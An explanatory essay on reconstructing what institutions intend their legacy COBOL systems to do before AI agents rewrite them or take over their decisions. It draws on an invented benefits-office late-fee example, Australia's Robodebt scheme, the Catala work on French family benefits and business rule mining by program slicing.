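# Recovering an institution's intended specification from its legacy code before automating with AI agents

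## Institutional code and why agents need more than the code

Institutional code is software that carries out an organisation's rules, such as a payroll system, an insurer's claims system or a program that calculates pensions. Much of it is decades old. Banks, insurers and public agencies have begun to use AI agents on it. An agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools over many steps. Some agents rewrite the old program in a modern language, while others take over decisions that the program and staff used to make together. In both cases, someone must first establish what the institution intends, and the old program is an indispensable but incomplete guide to that. Specification recovery is the use of code, records and people's knowledge to reconstruct a statement of what the system should do.

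### How the program became the record

Much institutional code is in COBOL, the Common Business Oriented Language, which dates from 1959 and was designed for offices. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) explains that back offices already had routines for selecting, sorting and summarising punch cards, and that a COBOL program could reproduce them in a notation somewhat like English. Programmers mostly coded the routines as they were. Bill Hinshaw, who started in the early 1960s and now runs a consultancy of veteran COBOL programmers, recalls in the same article that most people in his client organisations did not know what a computer was. He had to get the business rules from them while learning what the business did.

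Institutions stayed with COBOL largely because, for decades, moving their programs to another language would have cost more than it gained. The programs also handled enormous volumes of work reliably, and attempts to rewrite such systems from scratch tended to fail. One newspaper company tried from 2006 to 2009 to redevelop its home-delivery system, which had more than two million lines of COBOL covering billing, customer accounts and delivery routes. The attempt failed, and in 2015 the company turned to translating the code instead, as *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (2018) recounts.

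Very large bodies of old code are still in use. The Bank of New York Mellon counted 112,500 COBOL programs and 343 million lines in 2012, according to Increment. The US Social Security Administration had over 60 million lines of COBOL in June 2010, according to its Office of the Inspector General, and ran its retirement and disability claims on them. In 2025, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 69 old federal systems and identified 11 as most in need of modernisation. Eight of those 11 used outdated languages. Both Treasury systems on the list run on COBOL and also on assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions.

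In Hinshaw's early years the staff held the rules and the program was a copy, but the program has since largely become the original. The Social Security Administration's *IT Modernization Plan* (2017) describes 30 to 40 years in which each change of law, regulation or policy meant another change to the core systems, and nobody fundamentally redesigned them. Suppose a legislature exempts some group from a charge. A programmer adds a condition, and somebody may or may not amend the manual. Twenty years later the programmer retires, and the condition still runs every night. The plan argues for haste on the ground that the remaining staff who know the old systems will soon be gone. A year earlier the agency's chief information officer, Rob Klopp, had said that a program newly upgraded to a current web standard was "the same 80-year-old business process". According to Route Fifty's *Rewriting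 business processes key to SSA modernization* (2016), he advised understanding the rules inside the old systems and then rewriting them.

Public agencies have a legal reason to recover what their old code was meant to do. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI*, a 2025 brief from a US non-profit research organisation, notes that old government systems may hold decades of laws and regulations, and that any replacement must process cases consistently enough to stand up in court. Some institutions have little written record of their rules besides the code. APIS IT, which runs digital services for the Croatian government, had batch jobs from the early 1990s with little or no documentation and relied heavily on what its staff remembered, according to IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026). IBM was selling the solution, so its figures for time saved deserve more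 doubt than its description of the problem.

Recovering the rules from COBOL code is harder than its English-like notation suggests. Early COBOL lets a program jump from any point to any other and lets any part of it change any variable, so a single rule can depend on code thousands of lines apart. Later sections cover business rule mining, which extracts rules from code in a form that people can check.

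The code is also an incomplete record. It determines what happens to every case that reaches the program, even if the program does nothing with it. But it may not include the reasons for that behavior, and it doesn't record what staff do before they enter a case or after the program has processed it.

### A late fee in a benefits office

An invented example makes the gaps visible. A benefits office sometimes pays a family too much and asks for the money back by a set date. A late repayment draws a 15-dollar fee. Each night an old program goes through the overdue repayments:

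```
FOR EACH overdue repayment with no late fee yet
    days_late = today - due_date
    IF reason_code = "X9"
        hold the case
    ELSE IF district = "07"
        skip the case
    ELSE IF days_late > 30
        add 15.00 to the amount owed
    END IF
END FOR
```

To hold a case is to stop everything on it, fee and reminder letters included, until a clerk releases it.

The office also has a manual, which applies the fee at "30 days or more", while the program charges it only when more than 30 days have passed. The manual makes no exception for District 07, and no comment in the code explains why the program does. The manual defines reason code X9 as "address unknown", but the clerks enter it for bereaved families, who are then neither charged the fee nor sent the letters.

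In the benefits office, "the rule" could mean any of four things. *As-built behaviour* is what the program does for every input, mistakes included. *Stated policy* is the text of the rules in law, contracts, manuals and procedures. *Working practice* is what staff do day to day, including steps they take outside the software. The *intended specification* is a statement of what the system should do that those with authority over it would endorse on reflection, and nobody in the office has ever written one.

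| Case | As-built behaviour | Stated policy | Working practice | Intended specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment exactly 30 days late | No fee | Fee | Clerks leave it to the program | Unsettled |
| Repayment from District 07, 60 days late | No fee | Fee | Clerks leave it to the program | Unsettled |
| Bereaved family, address known | Hold, if the case carries X9 | X9 does not apply, so fee | Clerks enter X9 | Probably some relief, but nobody with authority has defined it |

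Anyone who compares the program with the manual will notice the thirty-day discrepancy, though the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. The District 07 exemption is harder to resolve, because it might be a deliberate concession or a trial that everyone forgot to switch off. For X9, the comparison reveals no discrepancy. The program holds cases marked X9, and both it and the manual define X9 as "address unknown", but clerks mean something else when they type it.

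A *business rule* is a condition and its consequence that matter to the organisation, such as "if a repayment is more than 30 days late, add 15 dollars". The line of code that subtracts two dates only helps implement that rule. A *tacit exception* is a practice that departs from the written rule, and that staff know and follow but nobody has written down as a rule. The clerks' use of X9 is an example.

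Real offices have practices that are just as invisible in the code. In *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks.”*, Nate Glubish, technology minister of the Canadian province of Alberta, describes two of the province's property and construction systems. Some employees worked full time copying information from one part of the old system to another, and others moved figures between spreadsheets by hand to work out what a building was worth. An analyst who read only the programs would have found the code at either end of this work but not the work itself. De Macedo and da Costa (2026), in *Reversa*, a framework for turning old software into specifications for agents, write more generally that some of the knowledge is in database queries, validations and comments, and the rest is in change history, actual use and people's unwritten knowledge.

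### Rewriting the program and taking over the decision

An institution can automate around its old code in two ways, and they make different demands.

In a rewrite, agents read the old program and produce a new one. The usual target is behavioural equivalence, meaning that the old and new systems give the same outputs for the same inputs. The clerks still enter X9 for bereaved families, and if the new program treats X9 as the old one did, the families still get their hold, even though nobody on the project learned what X9 was for.

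Institutions are already using AI agents to review and replace legacy code. The Government of Alberta's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (2026) announced on 6 July that agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had reviewed more than 466 million lines of government code in about 20 hours, and that one ministry planned to replace 185 ageing systems with 16 new applications. The announcement presents the review as a picture of the systems' health and security, which is much less than an account of their rules. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), published in August, examines a smaller case more closely. Its first author was responsible for moving two modules of a company's business-management system to a modern language. Claude Code, a coding agent, migrated 12 features, and the researchers then checked whether each one saved the same data and applied the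 same business rules as the original.

Translating code is becoming less of an obstacle. In *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, Smith (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's COBOL migration tests. An engineer with experience of hundreds of modernisation projects, writing for Microsoft (2026), says that converting code is usually the easiest part and lists poor documentation among the common problems of old systems.

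Even a rewrite needs some knowledge of intent. *AgentModernize* (2026), which proposes a method for keeping business logic intact, warns that tools which treat the job as translation lose implicit rules and edge cases, often without anyone noticing until the new system fails in live use. An agent could easily delete the District 07 line as a leftover. Few institutions want an exact copy anyway, and sixteen applications that replace 185 cannot be one. Wherever two of the old systems treat the same case differently, someone has to choose between them, and the code gives no basis for the choice. Glubish's team in Alberta went beyond the code for this sort of reason. Staff had recorded more than 50 hours of themselves working through every screen of the old systems, and the team used Google's Gemini model to turn the recordings into requirements. This captures a good part of working practice,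 but a recording of a clerk typing X9 would not include the funeral that explains the entry.

In a takeover, the agent makes a decision that a program and a person now make together. Social Security's online claims, as the Social Security Administration described them in 2017, are an example. The program moved a claim filed on the website through a queue to the main claims system, where an employee judged whether it was complete and contacted the claimant if something was missing. An agent that takes over the whole task must also do the employee's part, which was never in the code.

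Evidence of takeovers in 2026 is thinner, and more of it comes from demonstrations and vendors. At a symposium that Alberta's government held on 28 July, Cory Janssen, co-founder of the AI company AltaML, showed how to build a "digital twin" of a ministry from its institutional knowledge, with help from human experts. "We're basically taking how we work and turning it into code," Janssen said, according to Swensrude (2026), in *Province showcases AI approach at symposium*. Hinshaw's generation was doing much the same in the 1960s. Alberta already uses agents in some internal workflows, and the province's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies lists matching AI outputs to approved government sources among the difficulties. There seems to be demand for such work. Omri Kessel, who manages AI modernisation at Amazon's cloud business, told Whiting (2026), in *Pegasystems-AWS Alliance Targets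 Legacy Code Conversion, Business Transformation*, that customers want to apply AI to their business processes but their old systems prevent it. If he is right, many rewrites are a first step towards a takeover, and a rule that nobody understood during the rewrite will cause problems later.

A takeover needs more than a rewrite does, partly because there is less to check it against. A team that has rewritten the late-fee program can run both versions on last year's repayments and examine every difference. No program ever did the clerk's job, so the closest comparison is the file of past decisions, which shows X9 on a case but not why the clerk chose it. The inputs also differ. The nightly program receives a date, a district and a reason code that a clerk has already chosen, while the agent receives a letter and has to choose the code itself. De Macedo and da Costa observe that work on coding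 agents usually assumes that the task, the context and the test of correctness are already available. In the benefits office, the clerks supplied all three, mostly without noticing.

Suppose the office gives an agent the code and the manual and lets it handle late repayments from start to finish. A woman writes, with her address at the top of the letter, that her husband has died and she cannot manage this month's payment. The agent looks up X9, finds "address unknown", and leaves the field blank, as the manual requires. It puts no hold on the case, and on day 31, or day 30 if it follows the manual, it adds the fee and sends a reminder, with each step correct according to the documents it had.

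A capable model might well guess that the office would want to be lenient with her. It would then be making policy for the office, perhaps differently from one letter to the next, and the same common sense wouldn't help with District 07. The model could instead escalate the case to a person, but that works only if the office still employs someone who remembers what the clerks used X9 for.

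## What "intended" means when the author is an institution

A system's intended specification is the one that those with authority over the system would endorse on reflection. It is easy to find when one person writes software for their own use, because the author can say what the software is for. But a benefits program involves a legislature that passed an act, managers who ordered the software, programmers who wrote it and families who plan around it. These groups may have wanted different things, and some of the people involved retired long ago.

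The definition requires a statement because an institution has no mind to inspect. Several hundred legislators may each support an act for a different reason, but they all vote on the same text. The definition refers to what people *would* endorse because nobody has asked them about most cases. "On reflection" means after they have learned what the program does now, whom a change would affect and what higher law requires of them.

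Let B(x) be the program's output for a case x, and let I(x) be the set of outcomes that the responsible authority would accept in that case. The program behaves as intended on x if B(x) belongs to I(x). Often I(x) has one member, but it can have several, as when nobody minds whether a letter goes out on Monday or Tuesday. If the authority has never considered the case and could reasonably decide either way, I(x) is undefined, and research cannot recover an intention because nobody has formed one.

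A project team that prefers its own rule can easily persuade itself that a thoughtful board would endorse it. Any claim that an authority would endorse a rule therefore needs support from a recorded decision or from that authority's own answer.

### Whose intention counts

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, uses "orientation" for the problem of choosing which people an AI system should look to for its objectives and values. For a personal assistant, he takes the answer from the law on agents and principals. An assistant that books a hotel room should look mainly to the traveller, even if another room would earn its developer a higher commission.

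A public institution is a chain of such relationships. A legislature delegates to a minister, the minister to a department, and the department to the managers who commission software. People at each level may settle what those above them left open, but may not overrule them. A company has a similar chain starting with its board, though the law and customer contracts limit what the board can decide. So "those with authority" have to be identified separately for each rule. For example, a manager who can choose the wording of a reminder letter may have no power over the fee.

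Programmers have little formal authority but a great deal of influence. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), which introduced the Catala programming language for statutes, describes how French agencies build such software. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers code from that, often without going back to the statute. In interviews at one large administration, the researchers learned that the specification was often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to clarify it. The answers from those calls may survive only in the code.

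Sometimes a rule has no source. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) cites a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in no legal text or administrative material. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) uses the term "invisible policymaking" for design choices in software that officials must use. Under the definition, a programmer's choice is part of the intended specification only if someone with authority over the rule accepted it, or would accept it once they understood it. People who rely on a program also lack authority over it, though those in charge may owe them something.

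### The thirtieth day

Under the benefits office's manual, the late fee applies on day 30, but the program waits until day 31. Which is right depends on where the 30-day period came from. If a regulation sets the period, the manual and the program are both copies of that rule, and the regulation determines which is right. If the legislature left the period to the agency and its director approved the manual, the manual is presumably right and the program has been giving families an extra day. If a trainer wrote the manual by paraphrasing the program and put "30 days or more" without thinking about the boundary, the manual has no more authority than the code.

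Even a binding text can leave a date ambiguous. If a regulation gave families "one month" and the due date were 31 January, the month might end on the last day of February or on the first of March, depending on how the date is rounded. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) changes Catala so that a programmer can set the rounding for one part of a program where a legal source or an accepted interpretation settles it. It also adds an automatic analysis that tries to prove whether the choice of rounding can affect the result. If the choice cannot affect the result, nobody needs to ask the director about it.

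The two versions of the late-fee rule give different results, but only on that one day. If no regulation or recorded decision covers that day, the intended outcome is undefined until the director chooses one.

### Bugs that people depend on

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers have promised. Engineers call this Hyrum's law. In the benefits office, a local charity might have noticed years ago that nobody pays a fee on day 30, and printed a leaflet telling families they have until then. If someone changes the program to match the manual, families who follow the leaflet will be charged the fee.

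In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026) call a case "broken-as-usual" if the system departs from the product's original definition but the departure has become part of the product over time. They want tests to cover these cases when a company moves COBOL to Java, and their method compares the two programs on the same inputs. They advise reproducing the old behaviour first and redesigning only once people have confidence in the new system. This is prudent for a rewrite, but it postpones the question of whether anyone wants the old behaviour.

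Dependence alone cannot make a bug intended. Hyrum's law covers a bank whose revenue forecast depends on an overcharge as well as a family that depends on a day's grace. But the authority can take dependence into account when deciding whether to keep the bug. A director who learned about the leaflet might well decide to keep the extra day, and the rule would then be "more than 30 days" and the manual would be wrong. Twenty years without complaints do not amount to the same decision, since the director may never have known about the extra day. And if a regulation requires the fee on day 30, the director has no power to keep the bug, however many families rely on it.

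### French family benefits, coded from the statute

Merigoux and colleagues tried setting the existing program aside and coding the law directly. This approach, known as rules as code, suits areas such as tax, pensions and family benefits, where the law defines its terms precisely and leaves officials little discretion.

Statutes are awkward to program partly because of their order. Legislators tend to state a general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes pages later, while programmers usually handle special cases first. Section 121 of the US tax code, the main example in the Catala paper, lets people who sell their home exclude the gain from their taxable income. A later paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and a third denies the exclusion to anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

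Catala follows this order by using a form of *default logic*, in which a rule's conclusion follows if its precondition holds and none of its exceptions applies. If more than one rule applies, an order of priority determines which prevails. The code for each rule sits beside the paragraph of law it implements, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through them together. In the benefits office, the 15-dollar fee would be the default and District 07 an exception, but the programmer would find no paragraph to put beside the exception.

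The researchers coded the whole French family benefits calculation this way. Their code covered 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared their results with those of the state's public benefits simulator and found no discrepancy. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, 365 lines in an open project called OpenFisca. They found that OpenFisca had left out Article L755-12's exemption from the income cap for families with a single child in the overseas territories, a mistake the comparison had missed. The code was corrected after they reported it.

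The paper's abstract places the bug in the "official implementation" of the benefits, which here means the code behind the public simulator. The researchers did not examine the benefits agency's own payment system, and they give no evidence that the agency paid anyone the wrong amount.

The intent in this case is easy to determine, because the legislature had settled the point in writing and nobody would argue that a programmer's oversight should prevail over the article. The case also shows the advantage of starting from a source independent of the existing program. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* instead reverse-engineers the tax authority's program, which is written in a custom language dating from 1990. This can establish how the state computes income tax, but it would reproduce any mistake in the program.

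### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who had received welfare benefits, from its pilots in 2015 until late 2019. Parts of its software malfunctioned, but its central calculation, which was unlawful, worked as the Department of Human Services had designed it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

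The department compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what each person had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not explain the difference online, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Wherever the average exceeded the amount a person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. But the Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

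A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 16. Averaging spreads the $10,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, at about $385 each. If the income limit is $300 a fortnight, the student appears to have exceeded it by about $85 in every fortnight on benefits, despite earning nothing in those fortnights. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, argues in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging contradicted the policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

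The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process. The government eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement that added 475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

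The commission's overview makes it hard to say that averaging was intended, even though the department wanted it and the government wanted the savings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the Act. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging, the scheme's central rule, and stated that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of that proposal. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, NACC (2026), found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared.

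Even a fully informed Cabinet could not have made averaging lawful by approving it, because only Parliament could change the basis of entitlement, and it had chosen actual fortnightly income. Under the definition, then, the department's specification was never the intended one. Parliament can change the law to fit a practice, and governments sometimes ask it to. According to The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026), the government introduced a bill in 2025 to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than 4 billion dollars in welfare debts.

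Robodebt also shows how an outside check can fail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's business rules accurately reflected law and policy. During that investigation, the social services department at first sent the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and withheld the 2014 advice against it. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, partly by omitting that advice. An endorsement obtained this way is not an endorsement "on reflection", because the reviewer lacked the most important evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that every new policy proposal state whether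 it needs a change in the law.

### Starting from the law, and what the law leaves open

Robodebt is a strong argument for starting with the legal source. If an AI agent had extracted the business rules from that software, it would have recovered the averaging rule accurately, and the people who designed the scheme could have confirmed that it was deliberate. Only a comparison with the Act would have exposed the problem. Drawing the specification from the statute can reveal the code's mistakes instead of copying them, as happened with article L755-12. It also lets an official point to the paragraph behind a decision when someone challenges it. Boeglin adds that statutes and case law are authoritative and available in a form machines can learn from. In a bank or an insurer, the customer's contract and board-approved policies can serve the same purpose.

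Legislators leave a good deal unsettled. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines French housing benefits, which the benefits agency calculates with a system called Cristal. The researchers had no access to its source code, so they built a replica and met the ministry officials who write the housing law. They found that developers translating the law had made many small, unnoticed choices of three kinds: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". They also found that nobody had an overview of the whole area of law, and that errors in the published texts were a normal part of the work. A team that goes to the statute for the intended rule may therefore find a gap or a drafting mistake. Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, describes the programming side of the attempt to replicate Cristal, and notes that few earlier projects had tried to reproduce a program already in use in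 public administration.

Translating a statute from scratch also creates new errors. Escher and colleagues asked 15 small teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a tool for the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Most of the tools gave wrong legal advice and made the law seem harsher than it is, even when a law student had helped build them. The teams didn't notice these errors. The participants were students working to a short deadline, so experienced professionals might do better.

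Review by lawyers helps less than one would hope. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students a brief introduction to Catala, then showed them code in which one comparison sign had been deliberately reversed. Seven students were ready to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for people with no programming experience, but a reversed sign is a cruder mistake than the one-day difference in the late-fee rule. Language models may do some of the translation, and Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) built a benchmark in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* to measure how well they do it. However, gaps in the statute remain after it is translated.

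Defenders of the old code can add that it has been through decades of complaints and appeals. An odd condition, such as the one for District 07, may be the only remaining record of a case the office lost. That possibility is a good reason to investigate the condition before deleting it, but only weak evidence that the code is right. During Robodebt, tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averaging could not prove them, but the department recalculated only those debts and kept using averaging for everyone else.

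The code and staff practice are evidence of how someone filled a gap, and often the only evidence, but they cannot show that the person had the right to fill it that way. It makes sense to take from the law whatever the law settles, then use the code to find the choices that remain. Each of those choices needs an owner, so if nothing in the law or in any recorded decision explains District 07, the director needs to be asked about that line in the program.

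### Who is the user?

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, March 2026), an article on AI-written code, uses "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user could want one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or could want every repeated number removed, which gives 1, 3, 4. A coding model will produce one of these lists, and either will look right.

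Lahiri proposes to close the gap with specifications that a computer can check, but someone must also check the specifications. In software testing, an oracle is the source a tester uses to judge whether an output is right. According to Lahiri, the user is the only oracle for a specification, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

He suggests measuring a specification against example cases with known answers. It is *sound* if it accepts all the correct answers, and *complete* to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered ones. These measures can expose a careless specification, but they depend on the answers supplied. Suppose the benefits office includes a test for a repayment exactly 30 days late. If the expected answer comes from the program, "more than 30 days" passes and the manual's rule fails, and the results are reversed if it comes from the manual.

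In the example of the list of numbers, one question to the person who made the request would settle what they meant. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, asks a developer to approve or reject sample results in this way. In an institution, it is less clear whom to ask. The clerks use the program every day, the manager of the rewrite signs off on the work, and the families live with the outcome, but it may be that none of them has the power to decide the rule. The legislature may have that power, but nobody can send it a list of test cases and expect it to answer quickly.

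The nearest equivalent to Lahiri's user is whoever could lawfully change the rule, and for a single program that may be several people. They may know very little about the cases they would have to judge. In the benefits office, the clerks know what X9 means but cannot authorise it, and the director, who might be able to, has never heard of it.

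## How business rules are mined from code

The director of the benefits office cannot decide what to do about District 07 until somebody finds the line of code that exempts it, which in a real system may be one among several million. Business rule mining is the search for such lines, and engineers have used tools for it since at least the mid-1990s. *Business rule extraction from legacy code* (1996) describes a prototype that its developers had been demonstrating at industrial sites since June 1995. Language models have since changed how the rules are written down, but most current pipelines still begin with the older methods of code analysis.

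### The late fee, step by step

In COBOL, the core of the office's late-fee program might look like this:

```
210  READ-NEXT.
211      READ OVERDUE-FILE AT END GO TO FINISH.
212      COMPUTE WS-DL = WS-TODAY - DUE-DT.
213      IF RSN-CD = "X9"
214          MOVE "H" TO CASE-ST
215      ELSE IF DIST-CD = "07"
216          NEXT SENTENCE
217      ELSE IF WS-DL > 30
218          ADD 15.00 TO AMT-OWED.
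219      REWRITE OVERDUE-REC.
220      GO TO READ-NEXT.
```

An earlier job in the nightly run picks out the overdue repayments that have no late fee yet and writes them to OVERDUE-FILE. WS-DL is the number of days late, and an "H" in CASE-ST puts the case on hold. NEXT SENTENCE jumps past the next full stop, to line 219, which saves the record.

*Extracting Business Rules from COBOL* (Cosentino, Cabot and colleagues, 2013) describes a method, developed with IBM, for turning a COBOL program into a list of rules. In the first step, *parsing*, a parser applies COBOL's grammar to the program's text and builds a model in which every statement has a type, such as IF or ADD, and a list of the variables it uses and changes. The model corresponds one to one with the code, so this step loses no information.

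The tool then builds a *control-flow graph*, in which an arrow runs from each statement to every statement that could run next. Line 212 has one arrow, to 213. Line 213 has two, to 214 and 215, because the program may take either branch. The graph is especially useful for old COBOL, where frequent jumps mean that lines often run in a different order from the one on the page.

The analyst next chooses a *business variable*, one that stands for something the organisation cares about, either by hand or from candidates that the tool suggests. Cosentino and colleagues use three heuristics, which select variables that a calculation changes, that the program displays or asks a user for, or that appear in conditions. In the late-fee program, these select AMT-OWED, WS-DL, RSN-CD and DIST-CD. They miss CASE-ST, which appears only in a MOVE statement, so an analyst who relied on them in this program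 alone would not ask about the hold. The program has no variable for the fee, so the analyst chooses AMT-OWED, the amount that the fee increases.

The tool can now cut away everything that has no effect on that amount. This is *program slicing*, which Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defined after an earlier study had found experienced programmers doing it in their heads while debugging. A slicing criterion is a pair (i, V), where i is a statement and V is a set of variables. A slice is what remains after deleting statements from the program, provided that the variables in V still have the same values each time the program reaches i. (The definition covers only inputs on which the original program eventually stops.)

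For the late fee, the criterion is (219, {AMT-OWED}), and the tool works backwards from line 219. It keeps line 218, which changes AMT-OWED, and lines 213, 215 and 217, which control whether line 218 runs. Line 217 uses WS-DL, so the tool also keeps line 212, where WS-DL gets its value. It keeps line 211, which supplies the record, and the jump at line 220, which leads to the next record. It drops line 214 because putting a case on hold does not change what the family owes.

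Weiser proved that no algorithm can find the smallest possible slice for every program, because in some programs it would first have to determine whether a piece of code ever stops. Practical tools therefore keep any statement that they cannot rule out, so their slices can be larger than necessary. If the program calls external code that the tool cannot read, the tool must treat that code as using and changing every variable within its reach.

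Each path through the slice then becomes a condition and a consequence. The late-fee program has four:

- If the reason code is X9, the amount stays the same.
- If the code is not X9 and the district is 07, the amount stays the same.
- If the code is not X9, the district is not 07 and the repayment is more than 30 days late, the amount rises by 15 dollars.
- If the code is not X9, the district is not 07 and the repayment is 30 days late or less, the amount stays the same.

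An analyst would probably merge these into one rule: the fee is 15 if the reason code is not X9, the district is not 07 and the days late exceed 30, and 0 otherwise. The merged rule is easier to read, but it makes X9 and District 07 look like the same kind of exemption. The program tests for X9 first and, if it finds it, stops all processing of the case, while for District 07 it only skips the fee.

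Finally, the rules need readable names. Cosentino and colleagues' tool takes them from a vocabulary written by an analyst or already stored in IBM's development software, so DIST-CD can become "district code". It also links every rule to the lines it came from, so a reader who doubts a rule can check the code.

COBREX, an open-source tool from the research group RISHA Lab, follows much the same sequence as the IBM method. Both trace one business variable at a time, so they can miss a rule that involves several. For example, a rule about relief for a family might involve both the amount owed and the status of the case. *A-COBREX* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to rules with more than one business variable.

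### The rules that come out

Suppose the analyst mines AMT-OWED and then, having noticed line 214, adds CASE-ST by hand. The result would look roughly like this:

| Mined rule | Lines | How it compares with the office |
|---|---|---|
| If a repayment is more than 30 days late, the reason code is not X9 and the district is not 07, add $15 | 212, 213, 215, 217, 218 | Captures what the program does, with no sign that the manual starts the fee on day 30 |
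| If the reason code is X9 ("address unknown"), hold the case | 213, 214 | Distorts the practice, because clerks enter X9 for bereaved families |
| If the district is 07, charge no late fee | 215, 216 | Captures the exemption but cannot explain it |
| If there are no more records, finish | 211 | Not a business rule |
| Charge only one late fee per repayment | None | Missing, because the earlier job enforces it |

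The fourth row describes a common problem. Cosentino and colleagues had four IBM COBOL experts spend two hours reviewing rules mined from an application of about 6,500 lines that managed flights and pilots. The experts agreed that the tool had found every rule for the chosen variables. Their only complaint was that some rules still contained technical conditions, such as end-of-file tests. The test was limited, since it covered few variables and the experts came from IBM, which had helped build the tool.

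Hatano, Ishio and colleagues describe a technique for removing these conditions in *Extraction of Conditional Statements for Understanding Business Rules* (2014). Their example is a facility that charges adults 15 dollars, students 10 and children 5. A slice on the fee contains four conditions, but only two affect the price. The others check for a database error and stop children from becoming premium members. The technique keeps only the paths that reach the output, then discards any condition left with fewer than two branches. With line 219 of the late-fee program as the output, the same technique would remove the end-of-file test and keep the three conditions that matter.

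They tried it with eight reverse-engineering specialists at one company, who had to sort the conditions in an attendance system into relevant and irrelevant ones. In one stretch of code, slicing had kept all 12 conditions ahead of the output, and the new technique kept 7. In a longer stretch, slicing kept 23 and the new technique kept 15. The specialists sorted the conditions more accurately with the technique's annotations, but no faster. However, a narrower search can leave out real rules. A team that mined only the fee this way would miss the facility's ban on premium membership for children.

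### What language models change

Even with a vocabulary, the older tools write rules such as "IF NEED EQUAL-TO 1 AND QUANTITY MEAT GREATER-THAN 0". A language model can turn that into an ordinary sentence. *LLM Vs Rule-Based* (Chiranjeevi and Chimalakonda, 2025) used a model, given a few worked examples, to extract and summarise rules from COBOL. In a reading test, most participants found the model's rules easier to understand than those from COBREX.

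Models can also suggest meanings for cryptic names, but they rely heavily on the names to understand the code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the names in a program and left its structure alone. A model that had described the original program's purpose could then only narrate the new version line by line. Names like WS-DL and CASE-ST have already lost some of their meaning. Misleading names may be worse, since *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that they can skew a model's account of the code towards what the wrong name suggests. In the benefits office, a model with access to the manual would expand X9 to "address unknown" and produce a clear sentence that is wrong about most bereaved families.

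One remedy is to give the model more of the program's data declarations. COBOL programs list their variables in a separate data division, with a format for each. For example, the format 9(3)V99 allows three digits before the decimal point and two after it, so the amount can't exceed 999.99. *CoSTAR* (2026) trains models to explain the identifiers in a section of COBOL and to account for such constraints when summarising it. This helps a model describe what a field can hold, but not what clerks use it for.

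A model can also produce a fluent summary that completely misreads the business logic, as *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns, and old systems often have no documentation to check the summary against. Suppose a model writes that District 07 is exempt "because of flood relief", but the code contains only the exemption and no reason for it. A reviewer who checked only the condition would see that it matched the code and approve the whole sentence, including the invented reason.

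### Parsing first, generating second

The usual defence is to have ordinary software work out the code's structure before a model writes anything. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026) describes such a pipeline at a financial company with more than 3.4 million lines of code. A parser derives the control flow, the data flow and a symbol table, a list of every name the programs define. The pipeline passes these facts to an OpenAI model, which must return each rule in a fixed format. Checks then confirm that every program, paragraph and data element in the answer exists in the symbol table. Another step links each rule to the supporting code, and analysts accept or edit the results. The pipeline feeds their corrections into later runs as examples or glossary entries.

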